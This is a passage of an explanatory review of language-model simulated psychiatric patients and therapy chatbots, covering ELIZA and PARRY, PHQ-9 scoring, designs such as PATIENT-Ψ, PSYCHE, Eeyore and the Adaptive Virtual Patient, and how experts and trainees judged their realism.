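# Simulated psychiatric patients and therapy chatbots: realistic dialogue and accuracy over time

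## What these agents are and what counts as faithful

A simulated psychiatric patient is a large language model (a program that learns from text how to produce more text) that speaks as a person with a mental health condition. Its developers give it a written profile of the person's history, symptoms, beliefs and way of talking, and instruct it to answer as that person would. Trainee counsellors practise on these patients, and developers use them to test other AI systems that interview or treat people. A therapy chatbot is a language model that gives a real person emotional or therapeutic support, whether its makers built it for that or the person turned to a general assistant. *From Pattern Recognizers to Personalized Companions* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language models in mental health, classifies therapy chatbots under therapy and simulated patients under education.

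Only the therapy chatbot is strictly patient-facing, so the person who reads a misjudged reply may be ill. If a simulated patient overacts, a student picks up a wrong idea of depression, which affects a real patient only later, and a supervisor may correct it first. The two kinds of agent sometimes talk to each other with no human in the conversation, as in *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026), where simulated patients probe AI therapists for unsafe behaviour. In such tests, a bad chatbot can look safe because the simulated patient is unrealistic.

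Faithfulness also means something different for the two kinds of agent. A simulated patient should resemble real patients. A therapy chatbot may help without resembling a human therapist, but it has to follow the user accurately, and doing so over weeks requires memory. Hu and colleagues distinguish systems that keep nothing once a session ends from systems that carry a picture of the user from one session to the next.

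### ELIZA and PARRY

Both roles are older than language models. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes a program that searched each typed sentence for a keyword, used a template to split the sentence around it, and reassembled the pieces into a reply. It could turn any sentence of the form "I am X" into "How long have you been X". When it found no keyword, it gave a stock remark or reused something from earlier in the conversation.

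Weizenbaum's best-known ELIZA script imitated a therapist of the school of Carl Rogers because a psychiatrist is one of the few people who can plausibly act as if they know almost nothing about the world. If you tell a psychiatrist that you went for a long boat ride and hear "Tell me about boats" in return, you assume the question has a purpose and supply the understanding yourself. Cabrera Lozoya, Conway and colleagues (2025) point out in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Simulated Psychotherapy Client Interactions* that Weizenbaum never meant ELIZA as a treatment; he wanted to show how shallow such exchanges were.

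The first well-known machine patient followed five years later. Colby, Weber and Hilf (1971), in *Artificial Paranoia*, modelled a fictional 28-year-old post office clerk who believes that gangsters may come after him because he attacked a bookmaker. Their program, later called PARRY, scanned the interviewer's sentences for insults and threats and kept three running quantities, fear, anger and mistrust, with a ceiling of 20. An insult raised anger by a fixed share of the distance still left to the ceiling:

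new anger = old anger + rise × (20 − old anger)

If an insult raises anger by 25% of the remaining distance to the maximum of 20, anger goes from 0 to 5, but from 12 only to 14. After each exchange, anger fell by 1, fear by 0.3 and mistrust by 0.05, so five points of anger wore off in five exchanges, while five points of mistrust would have taken at least a hundred.

PARRY changed over time, but only within an interview. Colby and colleagues limited their theory to the 20 to 60 minutes of a diagnostic interview, and every new interview began from the same starting values, as Colby and Hilf (1972) noted in *Can Expert Judges … Distinguish Human Paranoid Patients from a Computer Simulation of Paranoid Processes?* They built PARRY to study paranoia and did not plan to use it for training. Cabrera Lozoya and colleagues find that chatbots that play the patient stayed rare even as chatbots that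 play the therapist became common.

Eight psychiatrists each interviewed PARRY and a hospitalized paranoid patient by teletype, without knowing that a program was involved. Colby and Hilf then mailed pairs of transcripts to 100 other psychiatrists and asked which transcript in each pair came from the program. Of the 41 who replied, 21 chose correctly. Computer scientists did no better, with 32 of 67 choosing correctly.

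A follow-up study, *Multidimensional Analysis in Evaluating a Simulation of Paranoid Thought Processes* (Colby and Hilf, 1973), tested a version of PARRY that picked its lines at random, whatever the interviewer had typed. Psychiatrists still could not tell it from a patient, with 34 of 69 answering correctly. Asking them to tell the program from a patient was therefore too blunt a test to distinguish a model of paranoia from randomly chosen lines.

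When the researchers instead asked psychiatrists to rate each reply on specific dimensions, PARRY scored higher than the patients on incomprehension, thought disorder, bizarreness, anger, mistrust and suspiciousness. It averaged 1.51 on delusions, compared with 3.06 for the patients, although it was built to simulate paranoia. These results came fifty years before language models made the replies fluent, and they show that an expert's failure to spot the machine is weak evidence of fidelity.

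### Human standardized patients

Medical schools have long used people for the same job. *The Association of Standardized Patient Educators (ASPE) Standards of Best Practice (SOBP)* (Lewis, Bohnert and colleagues, 2017) defines a standardized patient as a person trained to portray a patient in realistic and repeatable ways, and dates the method to 1964. *Contextualizing the ASPE standards of best practice* (Wallace, Krebsbach and colleagues, 2026) puts its beginnings in the 1950s and credits the physicians Howard Barrows and Paula Stillman.

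The balance between realism and repeatability depends on the purpose. In a high-stakes examination, the performer keeps closely to the case so that every candidate meets the same one, but in a practice session the performer can adapt to the learner. Educators also call these performers "simulated patients", which readers may now confuse with the software, so "standardized patient" is the safer term for the human.

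Psychiatric patients are hard to portray. *Standardized patients in psychotherapy training and clinical supervision*, a trial protocol, describes clinical psychology as late to adopt standardized patients. In *Standardized patients in psychiatry*, students and teachers were highly satisfied with the performers overall but rated their portrayal of depression and suicidal tendencies below their portrayal of other disorders. Depression is among the most common conditions a trainee will meet, and much of it shows in what is reduced or missing, such as speed, emotional expression and usual activities.

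*Simulation Training in Psychiatry for Medical Education*, part of this older literature, distinguishes an authentic portrayal, which an observer cannot tell from a real patient, from a valid one. The distinction applies directly to these agents. Authenticity depends on the observer. A slightly caricatured patient, with the ambivalence and contradictions left out, may convince a student but not an experienced psychiatrist.

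### A reply, a score and six months

Dialogue realism is how closely a simulated patient's words and behavior match those of human patients in conversation. For example, suppose a simulated patient named Nadia is 34, schedules school buses and has slept badly since a separation. When a trainee asks how she has been eating, she says she had cereal last night, standing up, and then asks whether there is another form to fill in. The reply is believable because it only partly answers the question, hints at a problem without naming it, and changes the subject.

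*From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026) includes a form for rating several aspects of faithfulness. Raters score a simulated patient from 1 to 5 on items such as patient-like communication, natural hesitation and guardedness, and whether information comes out at a believable pace. Another item covers whether the simulation preserves the severity and time course of the source case. A high score on that item shows that the model kept to the written case, but not whether real illnesses follow that course.

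Suppose Nadia fills in a PHQ-9, the nine-item version of the Patient Health Questionnaire. She rates how often she has had each problem over the past two weeks: little interest or pleasure, low mood, poor sleep, tiredness, changed appetite, feeling bad about herself, trouble concentrating, slowed or restless movement, and thoughts of self-harm or of being better off dead. Each answer scores 0 (not at all), 1 (several days), 2 (more than half the days) or 3 (nearly every day), so totals run from 0 to 27. Mild symptoms start at 5, moderate at 10, moderately severe at 15 and severe at 20. The PHQ-8 leaves out the self-harm item and runs from 0 to 24.

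Nadia's answers of 2, 2, 3, 3, 0, 1, 2, 0 and 1 give her a PHQ-9 total of 14 and a PHQ-8 total of 13, both above the usual cut-off of 10. A score above the cut-off is a reason to look further, but it isn't a diagnosis. In the PHQ-9's first validation study, which *Sex Difference in the Association between High-sensitivity C-reactive Protein and Depression* cites, the cut-off correctly classified 88% of people with major depression and 88% of those without it. At those rates, if 100 people in a group of 1,000 have major depression, 88 of them would screen positive, along with 108 people who don't have it.

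A believable total is also a loose requirement, because there are 30,276 ways to answer nine items so that they add up to 14. Some of those answer sheets would look odd to a clinician, but many would not. *The Average Patient* (2026), a study of how simulated patients fill in questionnaires, starts from the clinical observation that people of equal severity report different symptoms. For example, one person sleeps badly and has lost interest, while another feels worthless and cannot concentrate. A simulator can produce a plausible total of 14 every time while giving the same answers to the individual items.

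A faithful simulation has to meet further requirements when it covers six months of scores. Below are monthly PHQ-9 totals for Nadia, for a tidier version of her, and for Tom, a second invented person who is mostly well.

| Month | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 14 | 15 | 11 | 12 | 8 | 10 | 7 | 11 |
| Nadia, tidied | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 11 |
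| Tom | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The seven points between Nadia's average and Tom's are between-person variation, a difference among people. Nadia's movement around her own 11, from four points above it to four below, is within-person variation. Any score splits into these parts:

score = average of the whole group + (person's average − group average) + (score − person's average)

The first bracket is the between-person part and the second is the within-person part. A simulator can get one right and the other wrong. It might produce a realistic mix of mild and severe patients who never change, or patients who change realistically over time but all have the same average.

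A language model could fool a reader with the tidied Nadia. Every score in her row is plausible, and she improves by six points, more than the five-point change that Li, He and Wu (2026) treat as the smallest clinically meaningful one in *LongCounsel-8*, a benchmark for tracking depression across counselling sessions. But she never has a bad month. Her score falls by exactly one point six times in a row, which is steadier than the questionnaire's measurement error would lead us to expect. *Evaluation of the Teaching Recovery Techniques community-based intervention for unaccompanied refugee youth* cites a correlation of 0.84 between a first and a repeat PHQ-9. If totals in a group have a standard deviation of 5 points, which is about what Li and colleagues have in their data, that correlation implies a typical error of 2 points in one score (5 × √(1 − 0.84)) and of about 2.8 in the difference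 between two.

Longitudinal fidelity is how closely simulated change over days, sessions or years matches change measured in real people. It is mostly a property of a group. Some real people recover in a straight line, so one simulated patient who does so proves little, but a thousand would be strong evidence that the simulation is unrealistic. Nadia does not exist, so there is no true record to check her against, but researchers can check whether simulated patients like her improve, relapse and stay the same in the proportions that real patients do.

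Li and colleagues took five total scores per person, recorded three months apart, from a real longitudinal dataset. Of the 3,690 score series in their largest collection, half were stable, 29% fluctuated, 13% improved and 8% worsened. A simulator whose patients all improved gradually would fit a common idea of therapy but miss most of these courses.

According to *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* (2026), people whose depression does not improve stop filling in the PHQ-9 sooner than people who get better, so the scores in real records overstate recovery. A model that matched those scores perfectly would overstate it too.

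Nadia's clinic would keep her totals with a diagnosis code, a prescription with a start date and a list of appointments. This structured data, or information in fixed fields, has to be more exact than conversation. A patient sounds human when she says she started the tablets "in spring, I think", but a record is wrong if it dates the refill before the first prescription.

### The claim about dialogue and data

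Aghaee, Asgarian and Jeon wrote in *SynthAgent*, a February 2026 paper about simulating patients with obesity and mental illness, that earlier psychiatric simulators "demonstrate realism in dialogue but not longitudinal data fidelity". They cited PATIENT-Ψ, which plays patients for trainee mental health professionals, and PSYCHE, which plays patients to evaluate AI systems that conduct psychiatric assessments.

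The sentence is a remark in a literature review, and Aghaee and colleagues did not run either system or compare its output with patients' records. Neither of the teams that built the systems set out to generate records over months or years, so there was no such output to check, and "untested" would be a fairer word than "unfaithful".

The phrase "longitudinal data fidelity" also combines structured data with continuity over time, and a system might manage either and fail at the other. A PHQ-9 total from a single afternoon is structured data without continuity, while a simulated patient who remembers in the fourth session what she said about her sister in the first shows continuity without any structured data. The favourable half of the sentence needs as much evidence as the critical half, and the random version of PARRY is a reason not to accept it merely because experts found a transcript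 convincing.

To test the critical half, researchers would need to give simulated and real patients the same questionnaire on the same schedule. They would then compare the two groups on how much patients differ from one another, how much each patient's score changes, and how many patients improve, worsen or stop answering.

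## How a simulated patient is built

Most simulated patients work the same way. Before the conversation, a clinician, a developer or another language model writes the patient profile. At each turn, a program combines the profile, instructions and the conversation so far into one text, called the prompt, and the language model continues it with the patient's next line. Some systems then check and rewrite the line before the trainee reads it. The model retains nothing between turns, so the patient can be consistent only about what the program includes in the prompt.

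The simplest profile is a one-sentence instruction to act like a depressed patient. This tends to produce a patient who is articulate, well organised and eager to help. Much of the design work since 2024 has gone into correcting that.

### Beliefs behind the answers

Wang, Milani and colleagues (2024), in *Patient-Ψ*, built their patient on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which treats distress by finding and testing the beliefs that sustain it. Trainees in CBT learn to draw up a diagram of each patient's beliefs. Wang and colleagues wrote the diagram first, gave it to GPT-4 (an OpenAI model from 2023), and asked trainees to reconstruct it from the conversation. Here is how its eight parts might look for Nadia, the invented bus scheduler of the previous section:

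| Part of the diagram | Nadia |
|---|---|
| Relevant history | Father left when she was nine; recent separation |
| Core belief | I am bound to be abandoned |
| Intermediate belief | If I ask for help, people get tired of me |
| Coping strategy | Takes extra shifts, tells everyone she is fine |
| Situation | Her sister cancels Sunday lunch |
| Automatic thought | She's had enough of me too |
| Emotion | Hurt |
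| Behaviour | Leaves her sister's messages unanswered |

Core beliefs came from a textbook list of 19, grouped under helpless, unlovable and worthless, and emotions came from a list of nine. The other parts were free text. The team had GPT-4 Turbo summarise therapy transcripts, and two clinical psychologists then invented 106 diagrams inspired by the summaries, so that the cases would be realistic without using real patients' records. Each diagram has a single triggering situation. Helplessness appears in 94 of the 106 diagrams and worthlessness in 15. The belief "I don't deserve to live" is on the textbook list but in none of the diagrams, so a trainee could work through all 106 without having to uncover it.

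Clinicians had told the team that patients also differ in how they talk, so the psychologists wrote instructions for six conversational styles: plain, upset, verbose, reserved, tangential and pleasing. A reserved Nadia would answer briefly and vaguely, and a pleasing one would agree with whatever the therapist suggested.

At run time, the program put the history, the whole diagram and the style into the prompt. It told GPT-4 to let the diagram guide its answers without mentioning it, to hesitate as people do, and to reveal deeper concerns gradually. The prompt therefore included Nadia's core belief from her first line, and only an instruction kept GPT-4 from revealing it too soon. Wang and colleagues added no separate step to check replies or to track how much the patient had revealed.

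Two experts also disagreed about how often the simulated patient should name its feelings. One wanted more emotion words, so that the feelings would come across in text. The other, who worked with people in prison, objected that those patients hardly use such words. A simulated patient that names every feeling makes the diagram easier to reconstruct but is less like the second expert's patients.

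### A profile that doubles as an answer key

PSYCHE needed a patient for a different purpose, to test AI systems that conduct psychiatric assessments. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *PSYCHE*, ask the user for only a diagnosis, an age and a sex. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, then writes three documents, each building on the ones before:

- a profile that resembles an outpatient record, with the main complaint, symptoms, triggers, family history and the risk of suicide, self-harm and violence
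- a life story that fills out the short entries in the profile
- a behaviour sheet modelled on the mental status examination, in which a psychiatrist notes what can be observed, such as mood, amount of speech, train of thought and insight into the illness

An early prototype that had all this in its prompt still did not behave like a patient. It recited its symptoms in neat order, even when the behaviour sheet specified an uncooperative patient. It copied technical terms from the profile, never said "um", and talked at length when its speech was supposed to be reduced. Lee and colleagues fixed these faults one at a time with literal instructions. They explained that symptoms are not organised in a patient's mind as they are in the profile, asked for vague everyday wording, and defined reduced speech as about one to three words per answer.

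Because the profile exists before the interview, it can also serve as the answer key. After the interview, the program asks the assessment agent about 24 elements one by one ("What is the patient's mood?") and compares each answer with the stored value:

total = sum over all elements of (weight × marks for the answer)

Suicide, self-harm and violence have a weight of 5, observed behaviour 2, and facts the patient reports, such as what set off the illness, 1. Some elements allow partial credit for close answers, but an agent that underestimates the risk of self-harm or homicide scores zero for that element.

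Using the profile as an answer key works only if the patient displays what the profile contains. The profile of the simulated patient with bipolar disorder set the risk of homicide to "high", but all ten psychiatrists who interviewed the patient judged that it failed to show this. An agent that reported a low risk after the same conversation would have correctly described what it heard, yet scored zero on one of the most heavily weighted elements.

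Lee and colleagues report a correlation of 0.85 between the automatic totals and a psychiatrist's totals over 20 interviews. The psychiatrist was on the team and used nearly the same marking scheme with the same weights, and all 20 interviews were with a simulated patient with major depression. The correlation is good evidence that a program can apply the scheme much as a person would, but much weaker evidence that a high-scoring agent would assess real patients well.

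### Checking each reply

PATIENT-Ψ and PSYCHE relied on technically skilled developers to turn clinical knowledge into prompts. *Roleplay-doh* (Louie, Nandi and colleagues, 2024) let counsellors do this themselves. A counsellor described a difficult case from memory, chatted with the resulting patient, and responded to its replies with praise, criticism or a rewritten line. A language model turned each response into a general rule, such as "Respond to encouraging words with hesitation, doubting their significance", which was then added to the patient's prompt. Twenty-five counselling experts produced 123 rules, with a median of five per patient. Their most common request about the patient's manner was that it say less.

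GPT-4 did not always follow the written rules. In a pilot, the team judged that 55 of 276 replies (20%) broke a rule or did not fit the conversation. Some replies missed one part of a multi-part rule. Others applied a rule at the wrong moment, such as by doubting encouragement that nobody had offered. One patient said "Hi" in the middle of a conversation.

Louie and colleagues therefore put a check between the draft reply and the trainee:

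1. A language model splits each rule into yes-or-no questions. "Use short sentences and avoid words like 'anxious'" becomes two questions.
2. It adds questions about ordinary conversation, such as whether the reply is consistent with what the patient said earlier.
3. It marks questions that do not apply at this point in the conversation, and answers the rest.
4. If any answer is no, it rewrites the reply.

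When judges compared checked and unchecked replies for rule-following, they preferred the checked version in 35% of cases and the unchecked version in 5%. They saw no difference in most cases. The check also covers only what someone thought to write down. If a counsellor never mentions sleep, there is no rule about it, and the simulated patient may report sleeping well and later report sleeping badly, unless the general question about consistency catches the contradiction.

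*MentalHospital* (2026), a simulated psychiatric clinic for testing AI doctors, checks the simulated patient's facts rather than its manner. The patient must cite the profile entries that support every reply, so that a reviewer can trace an invented symptom.

### Why depressive speech is hard to imitate

Liu, Brie and colleagues (2025) argue in *Eeyore* that prompting can make a simulated patient only so realistic. Developers train general-purpose models to be positive, supportive and safe, whereas a depressed client may be hopeless, harsh about herself and preoccupied with death. This training makes hopeful, tidy sentences more probable, and an instruction to play a patient has to counteract that at every word. In *PSI-Bench*, a test suite for simulated patients with depression, Hoang, Mehri and colleagues (2026) also cite safety constraints as one reason these patients are hard to simulate.

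A model may tone down or avoid dangerous content, and it may also be too helpful and give fuller, more orderly answers than a real patient would. Lee and colleagues saw signs of both in GPT-4o. When it filled in profiles for major depression, it tended to choose a low or moderate risk of suicide, so they set some of those values by hand. They suspect that OpenAI's content policies kept the bipolar patient from showing a risk of homicide, and they attribute the prototype's neat answers to training for helpfulness.

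Despite this ceiling, simulated patients can still discuss dark subjects. Under direct questioning, PSYCHE's depressed patient admitted to a past suicide attempt and a current plan. None of these teams has isolated the effect of safety training, which would require giving the same profile to one model before and after that training. Liu and colleagues found that their model outperformed GPT-4o, but the two differ in size, training data and method, so any of these could be the cause.

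To address this, they trained Eeyore, a small model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a language model), on conversations between people. They started with 5,618 conversations: threads from two Reddit forums on depression, transcripts of counselling videos and therapy demonstrations, and support chats by paid volunteers. They kept all the Reddit threads, selected support chats by their existing labels, and used GPT-4o to pick out transcripts that showed a core feature of depression, such as low mood or loss of interest. After rebalancing by severity and background, 3,042 conversations remained. People did not need a diagnosis for their conversations to be included, so Eeyore learned how distressed people write and talk in public, which may not be how patients talk in a clinic.

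GPT-4o also inferred a profile of the distressed person from each conversation, covering 18 symptoms graded from absent to severe, five distorted patterns of thinking and an overall severity. Experts who checked a sample accepted 85% of these traits, although more than half of the accepted ones were reasonable inferences rather than things the person had said. Training then had two stages. In the first, the model received a profile and the supporter's lines and learned to predict what the distressed person said next.

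The second stage, direct preference optimisation, used pairs of replies in which one was better than the other. For each pair, training reduces this quantity:

loss = −log σ( β × [ log(p(better) / p₀(better)) − log(p(worse) / p₀(worse)) ] )

Here p is the probability the model in training gives to a reply, p₀ is that probability before this stage, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the effect. The bracket starts at zero. If training doubles the probability of the better reply and halves that of the worse one, the bracket rises to log 4, or about 1.4, and the loss falls.

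Useful bad replies were hard to find because, after the first stage, the average reply already agreed with 96% of its profile. Liu and colleagues made bad replies by altering 30% of the profile, for example by changing a severe symptom to a mild one, and having the model answer from the altered version. They kept a pair only if the bad reply fitted its own profile less well and was still fairly probable under the original one. This gave 1,933 pairs, and expert counsellors added 250 judgments.

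### Patients whose state depends on the therapist

PATIENT-Ψ starts out the same for a tactful therapist and a rude one, and the language model determines whether the patient opens up to only one of them. Newer designs don't leave this to the model. *Scaffolding Empathy* (2025) was an early step toward them, with a simulated patient whose recorded state changed after every trainee utterance.

In *PUPPET* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026), clinical experts write the rules that move the patient from one mental state to another. The system classifies what the therapist has just done, looks up the patient's next state, and then has the language model write a reply that fits it. The experts express the conditions in propositional logic, which joins simple statements with "and", "or" and "not". In an invented example, the patient moves from "tentative" to "withdrawn" if the therapist gives advice and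 has not acknowledged the feeling. A mistake therefore has a predictable consequence, and the system can show the trainee which rule caused it.

Somebody has to write all those rules, and Mohta, Sethi and colleagues (2026) note in *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* that new kinds of patient and new scenarios may require more of them. *SimAI* (2026) instead puts its rules in the prompt, as a list of one-way links between thoughts, emotions and behaviours. The model writes out its new state beside each reply, which makes the state visible, but it still has to follow the links correctly.

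*Empirically Grounded Behavioral Adaptivity for LLM-Based Virtual Patients in Psychotherapy Training* (2026), a June paper from Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Utah, takes its transitions from data. An earlier analysis of about 2,000 hours of psychotherapy transcripts had estimated how a therapist's empathy and exploration (open questions and follow-ups) affect what the patient discloses next. In the Adaptive Virtual Patient, a language model gives each trainee turn 0 to 2 points on exploration and on three aspects of empathy, and a running score goes up by:

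increase = 0.2 × (0.15 + sum of the three empathy scores + 3 × exploration + a little random noise)

The patient is guarded while her score is below 4.5, shares personal details from 4.5, and may reveal the most sensitive material from 10. A neutral turn adds 0.03, so small talk would take 150 turns to reach the first threshold. According to the paper, skilled interviewing takes six to eight turns, but by the formula a turn with full marks adds 2.43, so two such turns would be enough to reach it.

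The program also keeps sensitive facts out of the prompt until the score allows them. This seems to work better than telling a model to withhold them. In 80 conversations with 20 clinicians and trainees, average disclosure by the adaptive patients rose from about 1 to 2 on a three-point scale, while prompt-only versions of the same characters began near 1.7 and stayed there. This comparison favored the adaptive patients, because the prompt-only versions were given all the sensitive facts and no instruction to hold back. The researchers then added such an instruction and replayed the recorded trainee turns. The prompt-only patients still disclosed sensitive material in 42% of turns, compared with 15% for the adaptive ones.

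Some of the evidence is circular, since the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, generated the replies, scored the trainees and rated the disclosure. Empathy had almost no measurable effect on disclosure, although the formula counts it toward the score. Four excellent open questions in a row, with no warmth, would take the patient past the first threshold. The score never goes down, so a trainee who has earned the patient's trust cannot lose it.

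In Mohta and colleagues' design, which is still in progress, trust rises when the clinician is considerate and falls when the clinician is dismissive. The patient can reveal a hidden fact only when trust reaches the threshold set for that fact and a further condition is met. A learning algorithm chooses among 672 combinations of feeling, stance, type of reply and intensity. It learns from an automatic evaluator's scores for the replies, and can also learn from clinicians' feedback. The evaluator's scores reflect a judgment of how a suitable patient would behave, which may differ from how real patients behave.

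### One question, three patients

Suppose a trainee asks Nadia, "What have the evenings been like since he moved out?" The replies below are illustrative, not the output of any system.

A model prompted only to "act like a patient with depression after a separation" might answer, "The evenings are the hardest. I've been experiencing low mood and insomnia, and I've noticed I'm isolating myself from people who care about me." The trainee learns three symptoms from one question and has little left to find out.

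With the belief diagram and the reserved style in its prompt, the model might write: "Quiet. My sister was coming on Sunday, then she couldn't. It's fine, she's got her own life." The answer reflects the belief about being abandoned but doesn't state it, so the trainee has to notice that Nadia brought up her sister when asked about evenings.

The state-based patient's answer depends on the earlier turns. In the Adaptive Virtual Patient's formula, ignoring noise, a good open question with no expression of empathy adds 0.2 × (0.15 + 3 × 2) = 1.23 to the score. If this is the trainee's first question, the score rises from 0 to 1.23 and Nadia stays guarded. She might reply, "Fine. Busy, with the new routes." If earlier turns have brought the score to 3.6, the same question raises it to 4.83, past the threshold. The program then adds personal topics to the prompt, and Nadia might say, "I eat standing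 up. If I sit down at the table I can see his chair."

### Dates and measured scores

What a design stores limits what its patient can be right about.

| Design | What it stores | What has no place in it |
|---|---|---|
| PATIENT-Ψ | History, beliefs, one situation, a style of talking | Symptom scores, dated episodes |
| PSYCHE | Symptoms and their duration, risk levels, life story, mental state on one occasion | Repeated measurements |
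| Roleplay-doh | A case description and rules of behaviour | Fixed fields for symptoms, scores or dates |
| Eeyore | Background, situation, graded symptoms, overall severity | Length of the depression, current treatment |
| PUPPET | Mental states and the therapist actions that change them | Change that comes with time alone |
| Adaptive Virtual Patient | A disclosure score and topics for each level | Change in the illness itself |

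Eeyore's profile doesn't record how long the depression has lasted or what treatment the client is receiving. Experts who tried the model asked for both fields, but Liu and colleagues left them out because they could not extract them reliably from the conversations. The profile's severity grades resemble the bands of the PHQ-9, but GPT-4o inferred them from the conversations, not from a completed questionnaire. The grades are also coarse. Nadia's totals of 14, 11, 12 and 10 all fall in the moderate band, so a profile that stored only the band would miss most of her improvement.

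The PsyCPG profiles in *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (October 2026) handle time better. A second language model call extracts a ledger of facts from each profile and records each fact's type and time frame and how readily the patient should disclose it. If the ledger places Nadia's insomnia after the separation, she has a recorded order to follow when a trainee asks which came first. But the ledger covers a single case history only up to the day of the interview. Neither it nor any design in the table has a rule for what happens to Nadia's illness between appointments, so a developer who wants her PHQ-9 total for next month must supply it or use whatever the model generates.

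## How experts and trainees judge the dialogue

People who try out a simulated patient can judge whether it sounds real, whether it matches its profile, or whether it would be useful for training, and these judgments can differ. If Nadia tells a trainee, "My core belief is that I'm bound to be abandoned," she matches her profile but doesn't sound like a patient. She could also sound real when talking about her sister but show no fear of being left, so that a trainee couldn't work out the core belief listed in the answer key.

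### Does it sound real?

Wang and colleagues asked 20 mental health practitioners to hold two conversations with PATIENT-Ψ and two with a plain GPT-4 patient, in random order. The plain patient had only an instruction to act like someone with problems such as depression and anxiety, with no belief diagram or conversational style. On a scale from −2 (plain GPT-4 is much closer to real patients) to +2 (PATIENT-Ψ is much closer), the experts' average rating was 1.3. One expert said that sessions with the plain patient felt "almost like doing therapy with a therapist".

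PATIENT-Ψ's advantage was 1.3 for conversational style and 1.1 for emotional states, but only 0.6 for unhelpful patterns of thought, which are the main content of the belief diagram. Much of the gain may therefore have come from the short instructions to be reserved, upset or tangential. Only PATIENT-Ψ came with an answer key, so the experts could tell the systems apart. They compared both systems with their memories of patients, not with recordings or transcripts of real sessions.

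Cabrera Lozoya and colleagues found that a simulated patient can tell a believable story and still sound robotic. They built two GPT-4 patients, Alice, who has generalised anxiety, and Luke, who has depression. Sixteen professionals, most of them clinical psychologists, held 29 sessions with them, averaging 43 minutes. In 14 of Alice's 15 sessions, the therapist found her narrative coherent and convincing for someone with anxiety. But therapists found the patient too robotic in 11 of Alice's sessions and 9 of Luke's 14. They complained that the patients replied instantly, repeated key words and were too compliant. When one therapist offered some validation without asking anything, the chatbot replied that it didn't understand the question.

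In a German study, *Using AI to Train Future Clinicians in Depression Assessment* (Herschbach, 2026), 135 medical students each spent 20 minutes interviewing one of three GPT-4 patients. The patients had mild, moderate or severe depression and differing degrees of suicidal thinking. Ninety-three students (69%) rated their patient convincing, very convincing or humanlike, and only two found it unconvincing. Most of the students had not yet taken a structured course on depression, so their ratings mainly show that the patients matched students' ideas of the illness.

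Rueda, Al-Shamali and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Psychiatry Training Using an Agentic AI Simulated Consultation Tool*, asked separately about symptoms and emotion. Nine psychiatry residents and five members of a clinical research team interviewed a simulated patient and rated it from 0 to 5:

| Statement | Research team | Residents |
|---|---|---|
| Responses matched typical depressive symptoms | 4.80 | 5.00 |
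| The patient conveyed emotional distress | 4.60 | 2.78 |
| It was easy to build rapport | 3.00 | 2.78 |

Some residents blamed the low scores they gave on having to type or on the lack of visual cues. The research team also typed, so typing alone cannot explain why the residents saw so much less distress. The groups were small, and one resident gave three zeros. Still, the residents gave a perfect score for symptoms, which shows that a simulated patient can have every symptom right without convincing an interviewer that it is distressed.

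### Does it match the profile?

Lee and colleagues had ten psychiatrists from outside their team interview seven PSYCHE patients, each with a different disorder. After each interview, the psychiatrists judged whether the patient had appropriately portrayed each of 24 elements of its profile. On average, 93% of these judgments were favourable. Several of the weakest results concerned things a psychiatrist observes during an interview. For example, only five of the ten psychiatrists accepted the bipolar patient's portrayal of mood, which was supposed to include irritability, and only four accepted its circumstantial speech (talk that wanders through needless detail before reaching the point).

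Matching the profile closely can make a simulated patient less realistic. The profile for post-traumatic stress disorder specified "true emotional insight", which means understanding an illness well enough to change one's behaviour. Half the psychiatrists rejected the portrayal. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that few people have that much insight at a first psychiatric appointment, so a simulated patient who followed the profile more closely would have been less typical of real patients.

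Knowing the profile may also make a match easier to see. Wang and colleagues' experts tried to reconstruct PATIENT-Ψ's belief diagram and then rated how accurately the patient had reflected it. They gave its portrayal of core beliefs an average of 4.2 out of 5. But when they had to pick the patient's beliefs from a list of 19, they scored 0.44 on F1, a measure that reaches 1 when someone picks all the right answers and no wrong ones. They scored 0.77 on the three broad groups of beliefs. Some of the misses may be due to the short sessions, which lasted about ten minutes, including the time to fill in the diagram. Still, the gap suggests that the experts recognised beliefs in hindsight that they had not identified from the conversation.

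In Herschbach's study, two experts checked 778 question-and-answer pairs from 23 chats. GPT-4 stayed in role in 725 of them (93%), and the experts judged 678 (87%) to be authentic. The experts had chosen chats in which students misjudged the patient's condition, to find as many problems as possible, so the rates may be higher in the other chats.

The profile can also be wrong. Two specialists wrote one of Herschbach's cases as moderate depression, but three others who read the same script all found two more symptoms, loss of interest and changed appetite, which made the depression severe. Of the students who interviewed this patient, 41% had judged the severity correctly by the original rating and 59% by the revised one.

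### Ratings of usefulness and evidence of learning

Wang and colleagues also asked the 20 experts and 13 social work students how much practising with PATIENT-Ψ would improve a trainee's skills compared with traditional methods such as role-play with classmates. On the same scale from −2 to +2, the experts rated it 1.7 and the students 1.6. Both groups made these predictions after two short conversations. Wang and colleagues note that they measured only perceived improvement and that showing a real gain in skill would require randomized trials.

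Trainees may like a simulated patient because it is easy to work with, so its popularity is weak evidence that they learn from it. One therapist described Alice, a simulated patient, as "eager to try whatever you give them". A trainee who practises only with patients like Alice may gain confidence without learning what to do when a client refuses to try something.

In Herschbach's study, 106 of the 135 students said they would use the simulated patient at least sometimes if it were regularly available. Students judged the severity of depression correctly in 60% of cases, including all 38 interviews with the severely depressed patient but only 23 of 48 with the mildly depressed one. The study had no earlier test and no comparison group, so these figures don't measure how much students learned from the exercise.

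The exercise exposed a gap in the students' interviewing. In 14 of the 23 chats that experts examined closely, the student asked too little about suicide or did not ask at all, despite explicit instructions to ask about it. Teachers can use this finding immediately. Finding out whether practice closes the gap requires studies that measure skill, such as the randomized study of practice with and without feedback.

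### Comparing the words with human transcripts

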